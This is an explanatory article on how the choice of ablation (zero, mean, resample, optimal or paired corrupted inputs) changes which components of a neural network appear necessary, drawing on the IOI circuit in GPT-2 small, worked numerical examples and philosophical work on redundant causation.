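# How the choice of ablation changes which route a neural network appears to use

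## Ablation, and what it means for a model to use a route

Ablation is a way to find out what one part of a neural network contributes to the network's output. A researcher runs the network on an input, replaces the part's activation (the numbers it computes on that input) with another value, lets the rest of the computation continue, and measures how much worse the output gets. Ablation is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer the computations inside trained networks. Researchers use it mainly to look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that they claim produce a particular behaviour. A component here is any part whose output a researcher can replace, such as an attention head, an MLP block or a single neuron.

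Ablation rests on the assumption that a component matters if and only if removing it makes the output worse. The assumption fails when a second component carries the same information. Removing either one may then change very little, and which of the two looks necessary can depend on the replacement value. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from transformer language models, whose architecture makes such duplicates common.

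### How components share information in a transformer

A transformer language model takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the computation in terms of a residual stream. In this stream, each token position has one vector, which starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds its output to that vector.

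Attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks add vectors to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, uses them to average the stream's vectors at those positions, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at the current position. An MLP block works on one position at a time, passing the vector there through a layer of nonlinear neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits.

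At any point in the network, then, the stream is a plain sum:

x = x₀ + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₖ

Here x₀ is the starting vector and each o is the output of an earlier head or MLP block. A later component "reads" from the stream by projecting this sum onto its own directions, and "writes" by adding a vector back. Suppose two heads both write along a direction that encodes "the answer is Mary", one with strength a and the other with strength b. A component that reads along this direction receives only the sum a + b, from which the two contributions can't be recovered. The two heads are content-equivalent, meaning they carry the same task-relevant information and a later component could in principle read it from either. The information then has two routes, or paths through components, to the output.

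Even when two components write equivalent content, a later component may not read both. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single head works in a small subspace of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write in separate directions. A component's output also stays in the stream until a later layer removes it. Earlier outputs therefore bypass every component, as *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) stresses. Replacing a component's activation leaves those earlier outputs in place.

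### The indirect object identification task

Much of the work on redundant components goes back to one circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, while "John", the subject, has already appeared twice. They called the task indirect object identification, or IOI. GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher score than the subject on 99.3% of 100,000 generated prompts.

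A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced something close to this procedure through 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream, which marks the name as a repeat. Induction heads write the same information, but they depend on previous-token heads, which have already recorded at the word after the first "John" that "John" came before it. The induction heads match the second "John" to this record and attend to that word. Both groups thus give later heads the position of the first "John", so they are natural candidates for content-equivalent components.

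The rest happens at the final word, "to". S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and pass the signal on, which makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name mover heads copy whichever name they attend to. On IOI prompts this is mostly "Mary", with an average attention weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues also checked the copying directly from the heads' weights. For each of the three name movers, the input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

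The circuit also includes negative name mover heads, which attend to the same name as the name movers but lower its score by writing in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging helps the model avoid high loss when it is wrong. Backup name mover heads do not normally carry the name to the output, but they take on that role if a researcher knocks out the regular name movers. The account covers only attention heads, because Wang and colleagues did not intervene on individual MLP blocks when they traced the circuit.

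### Clean runs, corrupted runs and faithfulness

Researchers usually measure how much an ablation damages IOI with the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averages 3.56 in the intact model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend it because a component that raises both names' logits equally doesn't change it, and because it is a mostly linear function of the residual stream. Probabilities, by contrast, exaggerate effects near a threshold and suppress them elsewhere.

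The researcher must also choose a replacement for the original activation. It can be zero, the component's average activation over a set of inputs, or its activation on another input. For the last option, researchers often pair the original prompt (the clean input) with an altered version (the corrupted input). Wang and colleagues made their corrupted inputs by putting three unrelated names into the same sentence template, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". No name repeats, so there is no single right answer.

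With two inputs, an experiment can run in either direction. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run and asks whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run and asks whether the behaviour comes back. If a is the clean input, a′ the corrupted one, c the component and Y the score, the two effects are:

- noising: Y(a) − Y(a, with c as on a′)
- denoising: Y(a′, with c as on a) − Y(a′)

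Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that these two experiments estimate different causal quantities, even though they look symmetrical. The rest of the network is in its clean state in one experiment and its corrupted state in the other, and what a component does can depend on that state.

The standard test for a whole circuit is faithfulness. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and compares what is left with the full model. Wang and colleagues measure the gap |F(model) − F(circuit)|, where F is the average logit difference, and a small gap means a faithful circuit. They also show that a faithful circuit can omit components the model uses. If a model runs two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, side by side and joins their results with an OR, either circuit alone is perfectly faithful, although the model computes with both. They therefore also require completeness, which means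 that the circuit and the model stay similar when one removes the same components from each. C₁ fails this test because removing C₁ leaves the circuit empty while the model still has C₂.

### Used, necessary and sufficient

The OR example distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse in circuit studies. A model uses a route on a given input if the unmodified model computes its output from that route, whether or not another route could take its place. This claim is about a single run. A component is necessary under an ablation if replacing its activation in a stated way lowers performance. This claim compares two runs and holds only for that replacement. A route is sufficient by itself if it can produce the behaviour while everything else is corrupted.

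Heimersheim and Nanda show how far the tests can diverge with two components, A and B, that both feed a third.

| The third component responds to | Noising A or B alone | Denoising A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | behaviour breaks | no effect |
| A OR B | no effect | behaviour returns |

The model uses A and B in both rows. In the OR row, though, noising either one alone doesn't show it to be necessary, because the other still has its clean value. In the AND row, denoising either one alone doesn't show it to be sufficient, because the other is still corrupted.

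A component can be sufficient to restore a behaviour without being the whole route. In another of their examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize": a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into the answer. Denoising the neuron alone restores the behaviour because its clean activation already reflects the head's output, but the head is still part of the route the model uses. A component can also seem necessary even if it carries no information about the task. Wang and colleagues warn that later components may depend on its average activation as a constant offset, so setting it to zero could do harm.

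### Overdetermination and preemption

In David Lewis's 1973 theory of causation, an event e causally depends on an event c if e would not have happened without c. An ablation applies much the same test to a component. But Lewis did not think causation required dependence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives a standard case that shows why. Two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other, seeing her pull the trigger, holds his fire. Her shot caused the death, although the dictator would have died without it because the other assassin would have fired.

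This is preemption, in which one cause acts and the other would have acted in its absence. In overdetermination, both causes act and either would have been enough, as when two rocks hit a window at the same moment. *Overdetermining Causes* (Schaffer, 2003) treats preemption and overdetermination as the asymmetric and symmetric forms of redundant causation. In both forms, the effect still occurs if one cause is removed, so the simple test does not tell them apart. The distinction matters for deciding whether a model uses a route, because both rocks broke the window but only one assassin killed the dictator.

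Philosophers disagree about whether each rock counts as a cause. Lewis thought that intuitions about such cases are unclear, and the simple counterfactual test implies that only the two throws together caused the shattering. Schaffer argues that each throw caused it, because knowing of one throw is enough to predict and explain the broken window, and because the window would have shattered sooner if that rock had flown faster. Anyone who calls each of two redundant heads "used" is siding with Schaffer. Bunzl argues that overdetermination never occurs, because without one of the rocks the window would have shattered slightly differently. Schaffer replies that by that standard, a hound baying in the distance helps to cause a murder. Interpretability researchers face a similar choice, because almost any ablation shifts the logits a little and they have to decide how large a shift counts.

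Later theories handle preemption by holding other things fixed. Joseph Halpern's modified definition of actual causation, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts, lets us keep chosen factors at their actual values while removing the candidate cause. The second assassin did not actually fire, so if we hold that fixed and remove the first shot, the dictator survives. This doesn't help with the two rocks, because the second rock was actually in flight and still breaks the window when the first is removed.

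### Mueller's argument about neural networks

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, brought this distinction to interpretability. He starts from the claim that nearly all "causal" methods in the field are counterfactual tests on one component at a time, so they miss the same cases the counterfactual theory misses, mainly those involving overdetermination. For example, two neurons, A₁ and A₂, both raise the activation of a later component B, and either can raise it most of the way alone. If B's response flattens out at high input, the second neuron adds little once the first is active.

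For example, suppose B = σ(A₁ + A₂ − 5), where σ is the logistic function, which climbs from 0 to 1 and levels off at both ends. If both neurons have an activation of 10, B is almost exactly 1. Setting either neuron to zero lowers B only to 0.993, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0.007. A researcher who tests the neurons separately sees two negligible effects and drops both from the circuit, although together they account for nearly all of B's activation.

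This can happen even when the neurons have different functions. In Mueller's example, one neuron detects geography terms and the other detects political terms, and both feed a component that predicts country names. They are interchangeable on a narrow set of prompts, and only more varied inputs would reveal the difference.

Mueller classes backup heads as preemption, and thinks preemption is easier to handle than overdetermination because one can ablate the component already found, then look for others that have become important. This requires finding the first component, and single-component ablation would miss it if its substitute were perfect, just as it does under overdetermination. Heimersheim and Nanda report that backup so far seems to be lossy, so the original component can usually still be found. Overdetermination leaves no first component to start from, and Mueller concludes that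 some search over sets of components may be unavoidable. Testing every set is infeasible in a large network.

He also warns that dependence does not always carry through a chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived without it. Similarly, one component in a network can strongly affect a second, which strongly affects the output, even though ablating the first leaves the output unchanged.

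Mueller argues that accepting a few missed components to keep the search tractable could lead to systematic omissions, because a network may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. Even if effects in networks are continuous, so that a partial cause still leaves a trace, he notes that researchers then apply a cut-off and discard whatever falls below it.

The objection still has some merit. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that effects there are often additive, which leaves each contribution visible. The residual stream adds the heads' outputs together, which is a reason to expect additive effects wherever heads write more or less directly to the logits. Redundancy can hide a component only where something nonlinear comes afterwards, such as a neuron or the attention weights of a later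 head. But in 2026 Vaidyanathan and colleagues, including Mueller, wrote that overdetermination and preemption "seem likely to be frequent", citing how common redundancy is in neural networks.

As a partial remedy, Mueller proposes ablating a component where it is active and injecting a high activation where it is not. A component enters the circuit if either test shows an effect. This would recover both neurons in the saturated example. It would also include components that the intact model never uses, because injecting an activation shows what a component can do.

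## How the replacement value picks out one of two equivalent components

Mueller's two neurons both looked unnecessary because setting either one to zero barely changed the output. When two components carry the same information, ablation can also make one look essential and the other unnecessary. Sometimes this difference comes only from the value the researcher substituted for the activation.

### Four replacement values

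Let C(x) be the activation of component C on input x, and let M(x; C ← r) be the model's output on x when r replaces that activation. The common ablations differ only in r:

- zero ablation: r = 0
- mean ablation: r = E[C(X′)], the average over a reference set of inputs X′
- resample ablation: r = C(X′), for one input X′ drawn at random and independently of x
- optimal ablation: r = r*, the constant that minimises E[L(M(X; C ← r), M(X))]

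Li and Janson introduced the last of these in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). L is a loss that measures how far the ablated output is from the intact model's output, and the average is over the task's inputs. For language models, they use the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

All four replacements are independent of the input x, so they give the model no information about it. A replacement from a paired corrupted input can contain information about x, because the two prompts usually share most of their words.

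*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), on attention heads in reasoning models, splits the output of a head C into an average and an input-dependent deviation: C(x) = μ + δ(x). Zero ablation removes both terms. Mean ablation keeps μ and removes δ(x), and resampling keeps μ but replaces δ(x) with the deviation from another input. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so zero ablation amounts to deleting C. Mean ablation amounts to replacing C with a fixed bias term, and either result could reasonably be called the model without C.

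Li and Janson average activations separately at each token position, but IOI prompts differ in length. If only one prompt reaches the last position, the average there is that prompt's own activation, which would identify the prompt. To avoid this, they pool all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

### A worked example

Suppose the correct answer to a task is s, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Component A outputs 4 + s and component B outputs s. A later component computes (A − 4) + B and clips the result to between −1 and +1. The score is s times this clipped result.

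In the clean run, the sum is s + s = 2s. The cut-off reduces this to s, so the score is s × s = 1. Both components carry the answer, and either alone would be enough.

Zero-ablating A makes the sum −4 + s, which is −3 or −5, so the output is always −1. This output scores −1 when s = +1 and +1 when s = −1, so the average score falls from 1 to 0. Zero-ablating B makes the sum s + 0 = s, and the average score stays at 1.

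Mean ablation replaces A with its average of 4, which gives 0 + s = s. Replacing B with its average of 0 gives s + 0 = s, so neither ablation reduces performance.

Resampling A replaces its value with 4 + s′, where s′ comes from another input, so the sum becomes s′ + s. Half the time, s′ equals s and the output is right. Otherwise, the two cancel and the output is 0, which scores 0. The average score is therefore 0.5, a drop of 0.5. Resampling B gives the same sum and the same drop.

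In this example, optimal ablation sets A to its average of 4 or B to its average of 0, because neither change increases the loss and no other constant can do better.

In all these cases, replacing a component's value lowers performance by d/2 on average, up to a maximum of 1, where d is the distance between the replacement and the component's neutral value (4 for A, 0 for B). Replacing with zero therefore lowers performance by the full 1 for A and has no effect for B.

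The constant can instead be in B, so that A writes s and B writes 4 + s. The sum A + B is still 4 + 2s on every input, and the later component still subtracts 4 and applies the same cut-off. The intact model gives the same answers by the same arithmetic, but zero ablation now picks out B instead of A.

| Replacement | Constant in A: cost of ablating A | Constant in A: cost of ablating B | Constant in B: cost of ablating A | Constant in B: cost of ablating B |
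|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Optimal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zero ablation picks out the component that holds the constant, which carries no information about the task. Mean and optimal ablation treat A and B alike, but they make each look dispensable even though removing both would break the model. Only resampling shows an effect from ablating either one, and it does so by feeding the model a false answer half the time.

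### Constant offsets in trained models

The example works because zero is an unusual value for A, whose average is 4. Zero is also unusual for some components of trained models. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) studies image models that process a picture as a sequence of tokens. Besides the tokens for patches of the picture, these models have a few "register" tokens, which have no place in the picture and collect information about the whole of it. Setting the registers of one model, DINOv3, to zero cut its accuracy at classifying images from 62.0% to 25.4%. Replacing them instead with the average register activations, random noise with the same mean and variance, or the registers from other images left accuracy at 62.0% or 62.1%.

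The image's class could be read from individual registers, so they carried task-relevant information, but the classifier didn't seem to need it. Parodi and colleagues conclude that the model needs plausible register activations, but not the information they encode about the particular image. They limit this conclusion to tasks that use the model's features without further training.

Mean ablation can be as damaging as zero ablation. Replacing the model's CLS token, which summarises the whole image, with either its average or zeros reduced accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes.

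The choice also changes the size of the circuits researchers find. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) went through GPT-2 small component by component and permanently removed each one whose ablation changed the output by less than a threshold. At the same threshold, zero ablation generally left a larger model than mean ablation. When the task was to predict the last letter of an acronym, such as the O in CEO, they could shrink the model by at most about 20% with zero ablation before accuracy collapsed, but mean ablation let them shrink it by 33%. That smaller model kept all the MLP blocks but only two attention heads, and it was right on every validation prompt.

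When the MLP blocks were not ablated, García-Carrasco and colleagues' mean-ablation method kept about 57% of the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified on IOI. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that their method discards some heads that appear important under other ablations because those heads can be replaced by their average output. They also point to heads that contribute very little, and to differences in the metric and the order of ablation, as possible reasons for the mismatch.

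*Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) ran the opposite search, looking for a small set of connections whose removal would stop GPT-2 small from generating toxic text. With zero ablation the search selected 12 of the model's 11,611 connections, and with mean ablation it took 84 to get a similar effect. The two searches weighted the toxic examples slightly differently (0.2 against 0.15), so the ablation may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results of the opposite searches are consistent, because if each zeroed connection does more damage, it should take fewer cuts to break a behaviour and more components to preserve it.

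### When the choice makes little difference

Many results hold when the replacement value changes. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ablating all five with zeros lowered performance by 40.6 points, and ablating them with averages lowered it by 36.3. This difference is well within the spread between samples. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) covers a task in which every example sum is one too high and the model has to continue the pattern. When the relevant heads were ablated with zeros, means or activations from ordinary addition, the model always gave the ordinary sum.

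The ranking of components can also stay the same when the replacement value changes. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP block of GPT-2 small ranks as the most important group of components for recalling facts, whether the replacement is zero, an average or an activation from another prompt. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, repeated their zero-ablation experiments with averages and report that their conclusions held, including that ablating the circuit for one task often hurts a second task about as much as ablating the second task's own circuit. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, selected the 1% of units (single coordinates of the residual stream) that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Setting those units to zero lowered seven language models'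 accuracy at telling the sentences apart by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for randomly chosen units. The selected units also mattered more than random ones under mean ablation.

The first two of these results come from ablating a group of heads together. If the group includes every component that carries the information, no equivalent component remains, and the network can't produce the answer whichever replacement value is used. That may be why the methods agree, though neither experiment was designed to test this explanation. Agreement on a group is weak evidence that the methods would agree about its individual members.

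The effect of the replacement value also depends on whether the experiment replaces the components being studied or everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) presents a method for finding the components behind a particular prediction. Replacing those components gave results within seven percentage points of each other under zero, mean and resample ablation. Keeping only those components and replacing everything else preserved the prediction in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled activations. The higher rate with zeros has little to do with the kept components. Zeroing also removes the components that were pushing against the predicted word, so its logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

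*Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation because mean ablation hardly distinguished its "reasoning" heads from a comparison set. In preliminary tests, mean ablation of either group lowered performance from about 60 to about 50. Zero ablation was meant as a harsh test of what happens when a group is switched off completely, which is the relevant question for somebody who wants to delete the heads. But a larger gap between two groups under zero ablation does not by itself show that they carry different information, since the worked example has the largest possible gap between two components that carry exactly the same information.

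### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson explain these disagreements by splitting the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the harm from losing the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm from information that the replacement inserts. This inserted information can make the model treat the input as a different one. It can also contradict information from the remaining components, which may put later activations into states that never arose in training.

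A classifier with two possible inputs illustrates the difference between merely removing a component's information and spoofing it, which means replacing it with false information. The classifier relies entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart, and its correct outputs are the probabilities (1, 0) for one input and (0, 1) for the other. If the component's information were merely missing, a sensible output would be (0.5, 0.5), with a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher inserts the activation from the other input, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong label and the loss is infinite. Both replacements remove the same information, so the difference between the losses is due to spoofing.

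In the worked example, deleting either A or B does no damage because the other still carries s. All the damage in the table comes from spoofing. Resampling sometimes makes one component indicate +1 while the other indicates −1, and the two cancel. Zeroing A has the same effect as overwhelmingly strong evidence that the answer is −1.

One could instead train a model to treat zero as neutral. Dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, does roughly this. Li and Janson caution that training a model to work with missing components favors spreading the same computation across many of them. Zero ablation would then measure deletion more accurately, but the model would have more equivalent components, so losing any one of them would matter less.

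### Why optimal ablation gives the smallest loss

Optimal ablation is meant to minimize spoofing. Li and Janson prove that no other replacement independent of the input can produce a lower expected loss.

Let g(r) be the average loss over inputs when component C is held at the value r. If an ablation method chooses its replacement R, fixed or random, independently of the input, its expected loss is E[g(R)]. The optimal constant r* minimizes g by definition, so g(R) is always at least g(r*), and therefore E[g(R)] is too.

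This result covers zero, mean and resample ablation. Because r* is a constant, it contains no information about the particular input. Other methods can't delete more information than this, so Li and Janson attribute all of their extra loss to spoofing.

Mean ablation is optimal in the special case where the loss is the squared distance between outputs and the rest of the model responds linearly to the component. In other cases, the average can be a poor choice. Suppose that in the worked example s is +1 on three quarters of the inputs. A's average is now 4.5, which is biased towards s = +1, and replacing A with it makes the output −0.5 instead of −1 when s = −1. Mean ablation of A therefore raises the loss by 0.125 on average, while the optimal constant is still 4 and doesn't raise it.

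In a real model there is no formula for r*, so Li and Janson approximate it by starting from the average and adjusting it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses a similar procedure to prepare replacement activations for circuit discovery, with up to 1,000 training steps per component. It trains the constants to make the model predict the task's text well, whereas Li and Janson train them to keep the output close to the intact model's. They prefer this target because an ablated model can outperform the intact one when scored only on correct answers. A search that rewarded this might discard components that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name mover heads in the IOI circuit.

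### How the methods compare on IOI

Li and Janson applied the different ablations to each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks on the IOI task. For comparison, they used counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement value from a run on the same prompt with different names. They regard it as the best earlier estimate of the effect of deletion when suitable prompt pairs exist, because most of the prompt stays the same and the replacement is less likely to disrupt the model.

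| Ablation | Average loss | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this loss, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

The proof shows that optimal ablation has the smallest loss, but the size of the gap is an empirical finding. For the median component, Li and Janson attribute nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation and two thirds of the damage from mean ablation to spoofing, the effect of inserting an unsuitable value.

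The correlations show that the choice of ablation also changes which components look important. Zero ablation ranks the 156 components quite differently from counterfactual ablation. Mean and resample ablation give rankings closer to the counterfactual one, and optimal ablation gives the closest. For the median component, the optimal loss is 88.9% of the counterfactual loss, but the average loss is 0.0035 under optimal ablation and 0.0296 under counterfactual ablation. The two methods must therefore disagree strongly on a minority of components with large counterfactual losses, which are the ones a circuit researcher would care about most.

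The correlation of 0.907 supports the claim that optimal ablation ranks components similarly to counterfactual ablation, without requiring paired prompts. It is less useful as evidence about which components the model uses. Both methods replace one component at a time, so both can miss a component when another carries the same information, and their rankings can still agree.

### What a low optimal loss leaves open

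Li and Janson built their method to determine how well the model could have done on the task without a given component. When two components are equivalent, the model could have done just as well without either one alone. Li and Janson also treat a loss near zero as confirming that the component "does not provide relevant information" for the task, but the worked example shows that this is too strong. A carries the whole answer and the later component reads it, yet A's optimal-ablation loss is zero. A near-zero loss shows that the model can do without A's information, which may only mean that it also gets that information from B.

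The same loss would appear if the later component ignored A and read only B. Resampling can distinguish these two cases, because a false value for A does no harm if the later component ignores A, but adds 0.5 to the loss in the worked example. Spoofing interferes with measuring how much a model depends on a component, but it can reveal that something downstream reads that component. By this reasoning, the register experiment is stronger evidence than a mean ablation alone would have been, since registers from the wrong image also did no damage.

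Optimal ablation can even favour one of two equivalent components. Li and Janson acknowledge that it doesn't remove spoofing entirely, because a component may normally convey such definite information that no constant is neutral. Suppose the later component in the worked example converts A to +1 whenever it is above 4 and to −1 otherwise, then adds B and applies the cut-off. Any constant substituted for A now becomes +1 or −1, which is wrong half the time and then cancels B's correct signal, so even the best constant increases the loss by 0.5. B can still be set to 0 without increasing the loss. Optimal ablation therefore makes only A look important, although either component is enough to produce the right answer.

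The opposite risk is that the trained constant makes the ablated model do well in a way the intact model does not. Li and Janson also used optimal ablation to test IOI circuits, replacing every connection outside the circuit. With this method, circuits of 1,000 connections had a loss 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. They take this as a sign that small parts of a model explain more of its behaviour than researchers had thought. But they concede that the method "may elicit mechanisms that were not previously used", especially when several computational paths lead to the same conclusion.

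They reply that dormant mechanisms should be rare on complex tasks because redundancy wastes computational capacity. That argument is hard to rely on for IOI, because the backup name mover heads are dormant mechanisms of this kind.

### A head that drives a feature only under zero ablation

A small experiment shows how easily the choice of replacement value can produce a claim about a circuit. An independent researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary, in this case 100 at a time from about 16,000.

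The researcher wanted to know which attention head drove a feature associated with induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. They made 2,000 test sequences, each with a random prefix, a pair of tokens, a short gap, and then the first token of the pair again. The model had to predict the second token, which it did about 58% of the time with the autoencoder in place. One feature was much more active on these sequences than on matched controls. In ordinary text, it responded to the second occurrence of a recently repeated word or phrase.

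The researcher then ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time and recorded the change in the feature's activation:

| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

In the zero-ablation results alone, head 3 appears to be the obvious source of the feature, and the researcher had partly written up that result before trying mean ablation. Mean-ablating any one of these four heads does not lower the feature, and the researcher reports that no head changes it by more than about 14%. Ablating head 6, however, reduced a different feature, one related to parallel phrasing, by about 30% with either method.

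The head comparison covers one layer of one model, with one dictionary size and artificial sequences, and does not include resample ablation. Retraining the autoencoder from two other random starting points produced a similar repetition feature each time, but the effect sizes come from a single run. The mean-ablation result could mean that many heads each contribute a little, or that several heads can each do the whole job. The researcher leaned towards the first explanation, with about 60% confidence, but had not run an experiment to distinguish them.

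The researcher attributed the disagreement to zero being a value the head never produces in training. That may well be right, but the mean-ablation result doesn't rule out that head 3 drives the feature. The averages came from the same 2,000 sequences, all of which contain a repeat. If head 3 writes a similar "this token is a repeat" signal on all of them, some of that signal remains in the average and still feeds the feature. Likewise, averaging A in the worked example only over inputs where s = +1 gives 5, which still signals an answer of +1 to the later component. Averaging head 3 over sequences with no repeats would be a better test.

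## What the corrupted input leaves unchanged

Replacing a component's activation with its value on a paired corrupted input can preserve a signal, as the average for head 3 may have done. If the activation depends only on what the two prompts share, the replacement is identical to the original. The ablation then changes nothing, and the component appears unused even if the model's answer depends on it.

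Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the prompt shows where it represents the language. Neither patch would reveal a component that registers only that the answer is a place, because the answer is a place in all three prompts.

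### The worked example with a paired input

In the worked example, the later component clips the sum (A − 4) + B, where A is 4 + s and B is s. If s′ is the answer to the corrupted input, patching A changes its output to 4 + s′.

- If the corrupted input keeps the answer, s′ = s. The sum is s + s = 2s, the output is s and the score stays at 1, so the cost is 0.
- If the corrupted input flips the answer, s′ = −s. The sum is −s + s = 0, the output is 0 and the score falls to 0, so the cost is 1.

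Patching B gives the same sums and the same losses. Random resampling draws each case half the time, which is why the loss was 0.5 for either component.

When the corrupted input keeps s, ablating the two components together still leaves the score at 1, because both replacements equal the original values. Mean-ablating both would lower the score from 1 to 0.

The corrupted input can also make one component look essential and the other idle. Suppose A works out the answer from one clue, p, and B works it out from another, q. On natural inputs the clues always agree (p = q = s), so the two components are as interchangeable as before. A corrupted input can break the agreement:

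| Corrupted input | Cost of patching A | Cost of patching B |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps both clues | 0 | 0 |
| Flips both clues | 1 | 1 |
| Flips p, keeps q | 1 | 0 |
| Keeps p, flips q | 0 | 1 |

### Identity and position in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found a pair of clues like this in GPT-2 small. The four S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit steer the name movers with two signals, one for the name to avoid ("John") and one for the position to avoid (where the first "John" stood). On ordinary IOI prompts, both signals rule out the same word.

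To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues built prompts on which the signals conflict. They gave both people new random names, exchanged the first two names, or changed the second "John" to "Mary". The last change reverses both signals. Combining these changes gave six datasets, including the unaltered one. They then ran the model on the original prompt, replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with those from the altered prompt, and let the later layers recompute.

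| Names in the altered prompt | Identity signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John … John (unaltered) | original | original | 3.55 |
| Anna, Peter … Peter | random | original | 2.45 |
| John, Mary … Mary | reversed | original | 1.77 |
| John, Mary … John | original | reversed | −0.99 |
| Peter, Anna … Peter | random | reversed | −1.96 |
| Mary, John … Mary | reversed | reversed | −3.16 |

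A simple formula fits these results with an average error of 7% of the baseline:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity

Each signal counts as 1 when it is original and −1 when reversed, and a random identity counts as 0. On this scale, position has more than twice the weight of identity. When both signals are reversed, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it originally preferred "Mary".

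The effects of the two signals are nearly additive. Reversing identity alone lowers the logit difference by 1.78 and reversing position alone lowers it by 4.54, for a total of 6.32, while reversing both lowers it by 6.71. So neither signal masks the other here, unlike A and B under mean ablation. However, a corrupted prompt can hide a signal by leaving it unchanged.

Someone who only gave the people new names would see a drop of 1.10 and might conclude that the S-inhibition heads work by identity and have a modest effect. If they only exchanged the first two names, the drop would be 4.54, and the heads might seem to work by position instead. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" would have the largest effect but wouldn't show which signal produced it.

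The consequences are worse for the duplicate-token and induction heads, which supply the S-inhibition heads with the position of the first "John". When Wang and colleagues patched these earlier heads from prompts with an altered position signal, the logit difference fell at least 88% as far as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When the prompts instead had different names in the same places, it fell less than 8% as far. A study that varied only the names could easily have left both types of head out of the circuit.

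Wang and colleagues had the same concern about mean ablation, because an average over IOI prompts would still contain the information that a name repeats. They therefore averaged over versions of their prompts that used three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template to preserve the grammar. These versions still all call for a name at the end, so the ablation would not reveal a component that only detects that a name should come next.

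### Corrupted prompts in current use

Li and Subramani describe their IOI corruption, the "S2-IO flip", as swapping the subject and indirect object names so that the right completion changes. If the swap covers every mention, "Mary, John … John" becomes "John, Mary … Mary", which changes the correct name but not its position. If it changes only the second "John", as the label suggests, both the correct name and its position change.

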